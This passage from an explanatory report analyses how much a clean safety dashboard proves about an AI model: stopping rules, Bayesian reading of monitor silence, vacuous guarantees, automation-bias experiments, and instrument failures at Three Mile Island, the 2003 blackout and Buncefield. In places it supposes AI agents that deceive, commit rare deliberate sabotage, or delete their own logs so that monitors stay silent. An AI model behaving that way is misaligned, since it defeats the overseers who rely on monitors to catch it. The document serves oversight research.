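A clean batch of test runs proves less if the team could discard failed batches and try again. A model that fails 10% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through a batch of 20 runs without a failure. If the team can run up to ten batches, the chance of getting at least one clean batch is 73%. An engineer can cause this without cheating, by finding a plausible fault in the sandbox after each bad batch, fixing it, and rerunning the test, but never looking for faults after a clean one.

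Extending a test has a milder effect. Suppose a team plans 299 runs and sees one failure. The exact bound for one failure drops below 1% at 473 runs, so the team continues to 473 and sees no more failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% can now pass with either no failures in 299 runs or one in 473, so its overall chance of passing is about 7.6% rather than the advertised 5%.

Developers can prevent this by fixing the sample size, the stopping rule and the threshold before the first run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends publicly registering the harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before making deployment decisions. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* would have been much less convincing if its 20% tolerance had been chosen after the 13.9% limit was calculated.

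### How much silence is worth

Row D has no list of test runs, only a monitor that has examined 12% of the traffic and raised no alerts. To judge how much this proves, the reviewer has to ask how likely the monitor would be to raise no alerts if there were a problem.

Suppose a problem leaves one trace, such as a single message in which an agent sends out a password. The monitor examines that message with probability c, its coverage. If it examines the message, it flags it with probability s, its sensitivity. The chance of an alert is therefore cs, and the chance of no alert is 1 − cs. Suppose also that the monitor never raises false alarms.

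Row D's record gives no sensitivity, so we assume s is 0.8. We also assume the reviewer starts with a 10% belief that there is a problem. Out of 1,000 such deployments, 100 would have the problem, and the monitor would catch it in 9.6 of them on average (100 × 0.12 × 0.8). It would raise no alert in the other 90.4, or in the 900 deployments without the problem. So 90.4 of the 990.4 deployments with no alerts would have the problem, and seeing "0 alerts" should lower the reviewer's belief only from 10% to 9.1%.

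This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(problem, given silence) = prior × (1 − cs) ÷ [prior × (1 − cs) + 1 − prior]

| Coverage (c) | Sensitivity (s) | Chance of silence if there is a problem | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 80% | 90.4% | 9.1% |
| 12% | 100% | 88% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 95% | 5% | 0.6% |

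Replacing row D's monitor with a perfect one would barely help unless the new one also examined more of the traffic. With full coverage, even 95% sensitivity would make silence strong evidence. If the monitor has crashed, its sensitivity is zero and the probability stays at 10%, no matter how many days pass without an alert.

A problem that leaves many traces is easier to catch. If there are 10 traces and the monitor has an independent chance of catching each, the probability that a problem exists despite no alerts falls to 3.9% even with row D's monitor. With 50 traces, it falls to about 0.07%. But these figures hold only if the 12% of traffic that the monitor examines is roughly a random sample. With a gap like the one in OpenAI's misalignment monitor, all 50 traces could be in traffic that the monitor never examines.

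The reviewer is guessing at the 80% figure unless developers have estimated it, which they can do by planting known problems and counting how many the monitor catches.

The 10% prior is a guess too, and a reviewer who started at 50% would end at 47.5% in row D. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that people should put what they already know into the prior, partly because priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that a cautious 95% bound can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. For example, if a company treats the 1,500 failures above as a prediction, it may spend its safety budget on the wrong problem.

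How much a clean test run should shift beliefs depends on the failure rates being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a benchmark of 520 prompts with no failures. This result raises the odds that the model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. It raises the odds that the model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

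The paper also calculates how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose a regulator thinks the higher and lower rates are equally likely, and considers releasing the more dangerous model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 clean prompts to choose between rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 to choose between 0.01% and 0.005%.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

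Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that absence of evidence is usually evidence of absence when somebody has looked, contrary to the common saying. For example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left some. The main condition is that the evidence is more likely to appear if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Failing to find it must then lower the probability of the hypothesis, though perhaps by very little.

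The condition fails if nobody looks. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, and row C has the same problem because nobody ran the deception test. Stephens adds that the observer must consider everything they know. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is not evidence that no bear came. An operator should reason the same way about an agent that can delete its own logs.

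A lack of alerts is evidence of safety to the extent that a real problem would have caused one. In row D, a real problem has less than a 10% chance of causing an alert, so the saying is roughly true. It is badly wrong for the monitor with full coverage and 95% sensitivity.

Brewer, a philosopher who works on geology, defends geologists who sometimes treat a gap in the rock record as evidence that something did not happen, even when traces might well not have survived. Brewer thinks this gives them a framework for investigating their other assumptions, such as how well old rocks survive. That is a good reason to pursue a line of research, but a release reviewer has to decide whether to approve a model, and assuming there is no problem doesn't make the model any safer to approve.

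### Guarantees that exclude nothing

Row E's guarantee is only that the failure probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability. Researchers have spent decades trying to improve on guarantees that are about as uninformative.

A generalization bound limits how badly a trained model can do on new examples, given how it did on its training examples. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial by Alquier, includes a simple one. With 95% confidence, and if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones:

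true error rate ≤ training error rate + √(ln(M ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples, and M is the number of models that training could have produced. The penalty grows with M because, with enough models, one will fit the training data by luck.

A neural network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so M is enormous. With a million training examples, the penalty is about 74, so the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most about 7,400%, which is as vacuous as row E's bound.

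Dziugaite and Roy (2017) explained in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* that one classic type of bound needs about as many training examples as parameters before it drops below 1. They also calculated what they believed were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for modern networks with many more parameters than examples.

A vacuous guarantee can be harder to spot when the natural limit isn't 1. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) calculates a certificate for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in bits of prediction error, where lower is better and random guessing scores 15.62. With about 32,000 calibration samples, the certificate guaranteed an error of no more than 20.11, which is worse than guessing. With 200,000 samples, the guarantee improved to 14.84, which is better than guessing. The model's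 measured error was 7.37 both times. A dashboard that showed a tick for "certificate computed" would show one for both versions, and a reviewer who saw 20.11 without 15.62 beside it would have no reason to object.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds for some much larger models. They fine-tuned billion-parameter models on tasks that software can grade, such as mathematics and programming. Their bound depends on how many bits it takes to describe what fine-tuning changed, so they compressed the change by an average factor of 14,796. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and their guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of their measured accuracy.

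Row E could therefore contain a real guarantee, but it would be narrower than the label "Mathematical guarantee" suggests. Zhu and colleagues bound the compressed model's average accuracy on tasks like those in training. Their theorem does not cover environments that change between training and deployment, such as live tools, and a model with good average accuracy could still commit rare, deliberate sabotage.

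### A result from another version

Row F's pass came from the previous version of the model, and the screen doesn't show the number of runs. If there were 2,000 runs, all clean, the zero-failure bound would limit the old version's failure rate to 0.15%. Two million clean runs would make that limit a thousand times lower, but they still wouldn't limit the new version's failure rate, because none of them tested the new version.

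A developer who wants to apply an old test result to an updated model might show that the update changed only the model's formatting instructions, or only a component the safety test didn't depend on. A reviewer can check this against the record of changes. If the developer retrained the model on thousands of new agent tasks, the argument is much weaker, however good the old result was.

Testing the two versions against each other usually takes more prompts than testing the new one alone. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer who only needs to show that the new version fails less than 1% of the time can rerun the original test on it and stop after 299 prompts if there are no failures.

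## Do people take silence as an all-clear?

Row D's "0 alerts" should barely change a reviewer's belief that there is a problem, but few reviewers will work that out with Bayes' rule. Experiments have measured how people actually respond to silence when they fly simulated planes, read mammograms, guess hidden numbers and judge news headlines. None of the participants used an AI safety dashboard, so applying the results to one takes some care.

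### A silent aid in a simulated cockpit

Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. Their most demanding job was to keep a circle on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events, and a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds unless they reacted.

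Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, but that the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six events and gave wrong directions for six others. The other students flew the same flights without the aid.

On average, aided students missed 2.44 of the six silent events, and unaided students missed 0.18. Pressing any button counted as noticing, so a miss meant the student pressed no button. The aided students still did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses, and the figures for wrong directions are calculated by subtraction.

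| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong directions | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the aid helped overall. But if missing an event the aid didn't flag is more than about three times as bad as any other mistake, the aided students did worse than the unaided ones. On a safety dashboard, such an event might be a deceptive model that no check flagged, and missing it could easily be more than three times as bad as another mistake.

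The unaided students noticed 97% of the six events but responded correctly to only 82% of the 88. The looser scoring of the six may explain the difference, or those events may have been easier to spot. If they were easier, it's even more striking that the aided students missed so many of them.

Excess trust can't be the whole explanation, because the aided students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but their average estimate was 81%. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, tended to miss more of the events it didn't announce (a correlation of 0.44 for each belief).

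In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Some learned about omission and commission errors beforehand, and some saw the word "Verify" beside every direction from the aid. The average crew missed 1.85 of six silent events, and none of the remedies made a detectable difference. But teaching students about the errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the usual training to 2.59.

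The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with omissions, because it appeared only when the aid gave a direction, and during a silent event the aid gave none. The experiment also found no benefit from a second crew member, which is more worrying for companies that rely on two reviewers to sign off a release. However, it had only eight crews for each combination of crew size, training and prompt, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

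### Mammograms with no marks

Professionals can make the same mistake in their own field. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Twenty professional readers used it to examine 60 cases, half of them cancers, and decided which women to recall for further tests. The researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the software failed, including nine cancers that it left completely unmarked.

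The readers missed so many cancers that the researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard. To find out, they had 19 other professionals read the same films without the software. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Cases | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
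| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the software and 54% when they didn't.

Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The unaided readers may simply have been more willing to recall people, since they did better on every kind of cancer and worse on normal cases. But that would not obviously explain why the difference between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. The aided group also had more radiologists, so it is unlikely to have been less skilled.

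The readers had some reason to trust a film with no marks. This software put about two marks on the average case, many of them on healthy tissue, so an unmarked film was fairly unusual. All 20 aided readers had used it in an earlier trial, where no more than about a quarter of the unmarked cases in any set were cancers. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody told the readers about the change. Of the ten who later filled in a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because there were fewer distracting ones.

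These readers reasonably treated silence as evidence, but they were wrong to give it about the same weight after the software had become much less sensitive. Nothing on the films showed them that it had. An on-call engineer is in the same position if an update makes a monitor worse at detecting sabotage, since the drop in alerts will look like good news.

The earlier trial, with 50 readers and 180 cases, found no significant effect of the software on average accuracy. Gains and losses seem to have offset each other in that average. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis of the trial, in which the software helped or harmed depending on the reader's ability and the difficulty of the case.

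### No message or "Cancer Absent"

When a film is unmarked, readers have to decide what the lack of marks means. Other systems give an explicit verdict on every image, much as a dashboard puts a green tick on every row. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) compared the two approaches in four experiments with a total of 152 students.

After some training, each student judged 300 mammograms. The researchers had edited a cancer into 30 of them. A message beside the image showed the computer's result. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 normal ones. The experiments differed only in the wording of the messages and in whether unflagged images had one.

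| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Overall, students missed more of the cancers that the computer had not flagged than those it had. In Experiments 3 and 4, where every image had a message, this gap was wider and the average miss rate was higher, so students missed more of the unflagged cancers when a message told them there was no cancer. They were also less willing to answer "present" on those images, so they may have demanded stronger evidence before contradicting the computer.

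The message "Cancer Absent" was correct on 180 of the 190 images where it appeared, or 95%, but the computer still missed a third of the cancers. The students got no feedback in the main task, and nobody told them how accurate the computer was. Even with feedback, they could have seen the message proved right repeatedly without learning much about the computer's sensitivity, because most images were normal.

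There are several reasons to be cautious about the result:

- The participants were students, and they had far less control over the images than a radiologist has.
- Different students took part in each experiment, so differences between the groups could have affected the comparison.
- Nobody judged the images without the computer, so we don't know how many of the unflagged cancers the students would have missed anyway.
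- In Experiment 2, students missed more of the *flagged* cancers than the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

Experiment 2 supplies half of the data on unflagged images with no message, so its odd result narrows the average gap for those images and makes explicit all-clear messages look worse by comparison. The experiments are decent evidence that such messages can increase misses, but weak evidence about how much. Experiment 1, which had a definite warning and no all-clear message, had the fewest misses overall, with no significant difference in false alarms.

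### Results that somebody chose to withhold

Silence can also be deliberate, as when a supplier publishes four safety scores and leaves out a fifth. Economic theory predicts that buyers will assume the worst about the missing score. Suppose every product has a quality from 1 to 5, and sellers can either disclose it truthfully or stay silent. Sellers of 5s will disclose. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so sellers of 4s will disclose as well. The same reasoning applies to 3s and then 2s, which leaves only sellers of 1s with nothing to gain by disclosing.

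Jin, Luca and Martin tested this prediction in a laboratory game, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper (2015, revised 2018). In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a random whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Senders couldn't lie, and receivers knew that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

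Senders reported over 90% of 4s and 5s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. In the groups that got no feedback, the hidden numbers averaged between 1.7 and 1.8, and receivers guessed between 2.2 and 2.3. So the receivers were suspicious, but not enough. Someone who ignored the silence completely would have guessed 3, the average of all the numbers. The receivers' guesses were about 60% of the way from 3 to the right answer.

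Telling some groups the true number after every round eventually almost closed the gap. The table gives averages for the last 15 rounds, counting only those in which the sender stayed silent.

| Group | Hidden number | Receiver's guess |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, same role throughout | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, roles changed at random | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback after every round, roles changed at random | 1.46 | 1.50 |

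Other remedies did much less. Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often senders had hidden each number, but this did not improve their guesses. Multiplying the payoffs by ten did not significantly reduce receivers' losses as a share of what they could have earned. Playing the sender also helped little, since people who had hidden their own low numbers still overestimated the numbers that others hid. Receivers also guessed too high in sessions with ten numbers instead of five, where the hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and the guesses averaged 3.4.

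Release reviewers rarely get feedback like this. If a reviewer approves a model whose deception test never ran, and the model happens to be honest, nothing reveals the mistake. If the model is deceptive, the reviewer may find out months later or never. Since most models that reach this stage are probably safe enough, reviewers could even come to believe from experience that missing results are harmless.

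### Headlines without a warning

Warnings on some items can change how people judge the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 5,271 people to rate the accuracy of 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw labels on six of the twelve false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the accuracy of unlabelled false headlines at an average of 0.229 when other headlines carried warnings and 0.220 when none did. This effect is tiny, but it was about a third the size of a warning's effect on the headline that carried it. When asked about unlabelled headlines, 21.5% of people in the warning group answered that fact-checkers had verified them.

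A second experiment, with 1,568 people, replicated the effect with a more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines. People who saw these warnings would consider sharing 36.2% of the unlabelled false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the group without warnings. Another group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. That group was slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than the group without warnings.

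Simple counting explains most of this pattern. Each participant saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. Stamping 12 of the false ones leaves 16 true and 4 false unstamped, so the chance that an unstamped headline is true rises from 50% to 80%. People were right to trust unstamped headlines more, but that meant they also trusted the four false ones more. Stamping 12 true headlines as well leaves four of each, and the chance returns to 50%. Pennycook and colleagues also built a Bayesian model, which predicts both the effect and its disappearance.

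This result differs from the mammogram experiments, where reassuring messages made things worse, because the "TRUE" stamp was given more selectively. It appeared only on headlines that fact-checkers had found to be true, and unchecked headlines stayed blank. "Cancer Absent" appeared on every image the computer hadn't flagged, including ten that contained a cancer. A green tick is like the "TRUE" stamp if the software gives it only to checks that ran and could have failed. If the software also gives it to checks that never started, the tick is worse than "Cancer Absent", because the computer had at least examined every mammogram.

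### Why people miss what nobody flags

One explanation for omission errors is that people stop looking. The unaided students in Skitka's experiment noticed nearly all of the six events on the same gauges, so the aided students could presumably have done so too. But the aided students do not seem to have used the attention they saved for flying, since their tracking was not significantly better and they reported just as much effort.

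People may also notice something doubtful and then take the silence as evidence that it is harmless. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some readers spotted an abnormality and then dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The software's makers designed it to help readers find suspicious areas, not to judge whether those areas were cancerous. In the earlier trial, readers who had been unsure about a normal case tended to judge it better with the software's output. This suggests that they used silence as reassurance, which helps when the case really is normal.

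The two explanations have different consequences for a release review. Giving reviewers a reason to open the sandbox log would help those who never open it, but not those who read it, see a strange error and decide that it can't matter because the row is green. The cockpit and mammogram experiments can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because they recorded people's decisions but not where people looked.

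It is also possible that many omission errors are not errors of judgment. Checking everything by hand takes time, and people who rely on a good aid usually do better than those who don't, as Skitka's aided students did. Alberdi and colleagues accept that ignoring a hazard when no warning appears may sometimes be a reasonable trade-off. On this view, the fault lies with a system whose silence is less informative than its users have been led to expect. This seems the most useful explanation for dashboards, because their builders can act on it. But it doesn't fit the hidden-number game well, where receivers lost money by being too trusting even though they knew exactly what a blank message meant.

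Laziness alone is not a good explanation either, or higher pay would have helped more. The tenfold payoffs in the number game are one piece of evidence. Another is *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. A bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect. When people had to type in the correct figure for every error they flagged, they flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures. A review process could plausibly have the same effect if challenging a tick takes more work than accepting it.

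The evidence on whether a more reliable aid makes people less careful is mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Bias in the Loop*, however, found no meaningful difference when the AI's suggestions in the first three tables were all correct rather than all wrong. Three tables may be too few to form a habit of not checking, and an operator who has seen a thousand accurate green ticks has had much longer to form one.

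### What recent AI experiments measured

Both of these 2026 studies tested for commission errors, in which people accept wrong AI advice. Every figure in *Bias in the Loop* came from the AI, and participants had to accept or reject it. The study therefore has no cases in which the AI did not flag a problem and a person had to notice it unprompted.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected *correct* advice far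 more often, in about 45% of trials.

The participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a release reviewer usually sees the tick first and may never form an independent opinion. These figures therefore don't establish that people are too sceptical of AI to be fooled by a dashboard. The samples also differ in more than military training, since the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

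Kahn and colleagues state that their design could not measure omission errors. In some trials, participants learned that their team could not reach them, which is close to what an operator would learn from a "No data" tile. The experiment then moved on without letting them reconsider their answer, so we can't tell whether the missing advice would have made them more careful, less careful or neither.

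### From silent aids to "no data" tiles

The experiments correspond to different things that an operator might see, and some of the matches are much closer than others.

| What the operator sees | Closest evidence | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| No alert from a working monitor | Skitka; Alberdi and colleagues | Participants had the gauges or films in front of them |
| A green tick from a check that missed a problem | Patterson and Kunar, "Cancer Absent" | Students judged single images, not a whole system |
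| A row with no mark, beside rows with warnings | Pennycook and colleagues | Participants judged news, with no duty to investigate |
| A test left out of a supplier's published results | Jin and colleagues | Receivers knew for certain that a result existed |
| A tile that reads "No data" | None of these experiments | The label tells the operator that something is missing |

The evidence that people take silence as an all-clear is strongest for cases where a working aid misses a problem. In experiments, both students and professionals overlooked problems that people without the aid tended to catch. Operators whose monitor has low sensitivity would probably do the same, although nobody in these experiments was watching an AI system.

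A false green tick over a test that never ran is one step further removed from these cases. It looks identical to a tick from a working check, so there is little reason to expect operators to be more suspicious of it. The consequences may well be worse, however. A student who doubted the aid could look at the gauges, and a radiologist could look at the film again, but the reviewer in row C has no results to look at and has to open the record or run the test.

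How people respond to a tile that reads "No data" is much less clear. They might investigate, or they might get used to the label and stop noticing it. The hidden-number game gives some reason for concern, because receivers knew that information was missing and still guessed too high. Chart-reading experiments, in which the gaps are visible, are more direct evidence.

The right conclusion also depends on why a result is missing, which a tile that reads only "No data" doesn't show. If a supplier chose which results to publish, the operator should think worse of the product when one is missing. If a sandbox failed for reasons unrelated to the model, the gap is not evidence about the model either way. But if dangerous models are more likely to crash the sandbox, the gap is some evidence that the model is dangerous.

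## What happened when operators relied on instruments that had stopped reporting?

Skitka's students faced no consequences when they missed a gauge, but the operators in this section were running a nuclear reactor, a power grid, a fuel depot, a large website and an airliner. In each case, an instrument or alarm stopped giving them correct information about a serious problem. Investigators later worked out what the operators saw, how they interpreted it and what else they could have checked.

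### Three Mile Island: a light that followed the command

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut itself down. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open.

According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), the control panel's light for this valve took its signal from a sensor on the solenoid, the electrical device that operates the valve. The panel therefore indicated "closed" once the system had sent the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Cooling water was still pouring out, and the leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until the operators shut a backup valve (the block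 valve) on the same line.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators relied on the light, believed the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it hadn't. According to the Commission, the same valve had stuck open about a year earlier, and the plant added the light in response. The light showed whether the command had been sent, but not whether the valve had closed. OpenAI's `request_paused` field has the same limitation.

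The operators had plenty of other evidence, but much of it had lost its meaning through long misuse:

- **The pipe below the valve was hot.** A written procedure told operators to close the block valve if the pipe went above 130°F, and it reached 285°F during the accident. But it had been well above 130°F for weeks, and nobody had closed the block valve. The shift supervisor put the high reading down to heat left over from the valve's normal opening.
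- **Alarms were sounding.** More than 100 went off in the early stages, with no way to separate the important ones. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even before the accident. The printer that logged them fell far behind and at one point jammed.
- **Emergency pumps were running.** An operator noticed this after 14 seconds, but closed valves were stopping the pumps' water from reaching the steam generators. Two lights showed that these valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. It took eight minutes for someone to discover the problem, though the delay had no significant effect on the outcome.

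The indicators correctly showed that the pumps were running and that the command had been sent, but in both cases the operators needed to know whether water was where it should be.

The light was only part of the reason the reactor was damaged. An emergency system had automatically started pumping in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100 because the water level in one tank was high and their training had taught them not to let the system fill completely. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency water on.

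An earlier incident supports the emphasis on training. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators also interfered with the emergency water. There were no serious consequences because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9% power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well damage the fuel. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what operators should do.

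The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required the display to use either a reliable valve-position sensor or a reliable measurement of flow in the pipe below the valve. It judged pipe temperature too ambiguous, because a pipe can be hot when a valve is open, leaking slightly, or recently closed. If several valves share a pipe, one open valve can also raise the reading for all of them. The President's Commission also recommended showing the actual position of valves. As an interim measure, it suggested grouping the key measurements on a single panel, since some relevant indicators at Three Mile Island had been on the back of the control panel.

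### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that stalled

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the northeastern United States and into Canada. The control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, used software that collected readings from power lines and substations. The software sounded an alarm when a reading crossed a limit or equipment changed state, such as when a line switched off.

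The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. After that, the operators' screens showed no new alarms, just as they would have on a quiet afternoon. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm process had probably stalled while handling a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it until the buffer overflowed. The rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate readings, but nothing alerted the operators to them.

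The table lists what happened next. "Tripped" means that a line switched off automatically.

| Time | Event | Who got a notice |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Remote consoles start to fail | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm process moves to the backup | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails | IT staff, by automatic page |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
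| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm process is still frozen | Startup checks report that all expected processes are running |
| 15:32 | A second major line trips | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | A third major line trips | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working | – |

FirstEnergy's operators concluded that their system was in good order and, on that basis, rejected evidence that it was not. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to report that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had tripped and come back on. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for this and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. A nuclear plant and two regional grid organisations called with other clues, but the operators did not connect them.

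If the alarm system had been working, the operator would have had a decent reason to doubt AEP's report of a tripped line, since a trip would almost certainly have set off an alarm. But the system had stalled, so the absence of an alarm was no reason to doubt the report.

Some control room displays gave false readings. Paper charts recorded conditions such as the total load and the flow on important lines. When the servers failed, the paper kept scrolling and the pens kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this. A stopped chart, or a pen lifted off the paper, would have been harder to mistake for a steady reading.

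The restart at 15:08 produced another misleading pass. The startup checks confirmed that the expected processes were running, so the IT staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm process was running but producing no alarms. The IT staff would have discovered this if they had asked an operator whether alarms were arriving. FirstEnergy told investigators that the IT staff did not know the alarms had failed until the operator mentioned it at 15:42.

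Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. All three lines tripped below their rated limits because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them, and one was carrying only 44% of its rated load. FirstEnergy also hadn't studied whether its system could survive another loss after a power plant shut down at 13:31. The regional coordinator, MISO, received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its operators missed them. Each alarm named a circuit breaker, and the operators had to look up which line it belonged to. Still, if FirstEnergy's operators had known that their alarms had failed, they could have used the 51 minutes between their last alarm and the first of the three major trips to scan the readings by hand, though the Task Force points out that this is slow and difficult.

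The Task Force noted that an alarm system can be set up to report its own failure, but that FirstEnergy's was not. It recommended better wide-area displays of the grid's state, with attention to the integrity of their data, and annual independent tests of control software. It also asked for tools to monitor computer health and procedures to ensure operators were told of any computer fault affecting their view of the grid.

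*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which set the industry's reliability standards, gave FirstEnergy more specific orders. The company had to fix the alarm software, give operators an overview where they could find critical failures without searching several screens, and write a procedure for telling operators when they had lost a critical function. The procedure would have helped most directly, because the automatic pages had reached people who knew the servers were down but didn't know what the operators could see.

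### Buncefield: a gauge that stuck while the tank filled

Buncefield was a fuel depot north of London. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol into its Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it on a screen in the control room.

At 03:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two British agencies that jointly regulated the site, explains why no alarm went off. The gauge had three alarms, "user", "high" and "high-high", but all three used the same reading, which had stuck below the lowest alarm level. Three alarms therefore gave no more protection against a stuck gauge than one would have, much as running the same test prompt 20 times can provide little more evidence than running it once.

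Staff routinely relied on the alarms, so the supervisor did not realise that the tank might overflow. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. By the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 06:00, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet.

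An independent switch higher up the tank should have prevented the overflow by sounding a final alarm and closing the valves on the incoming pipelines. Staff tested the switch by moving a lever, which then needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The company that supplied and maintained the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to deter tampering, and did not fit one. After each test, the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or was free to fall into it. The Competent Authority describes the result as a false sense of security.

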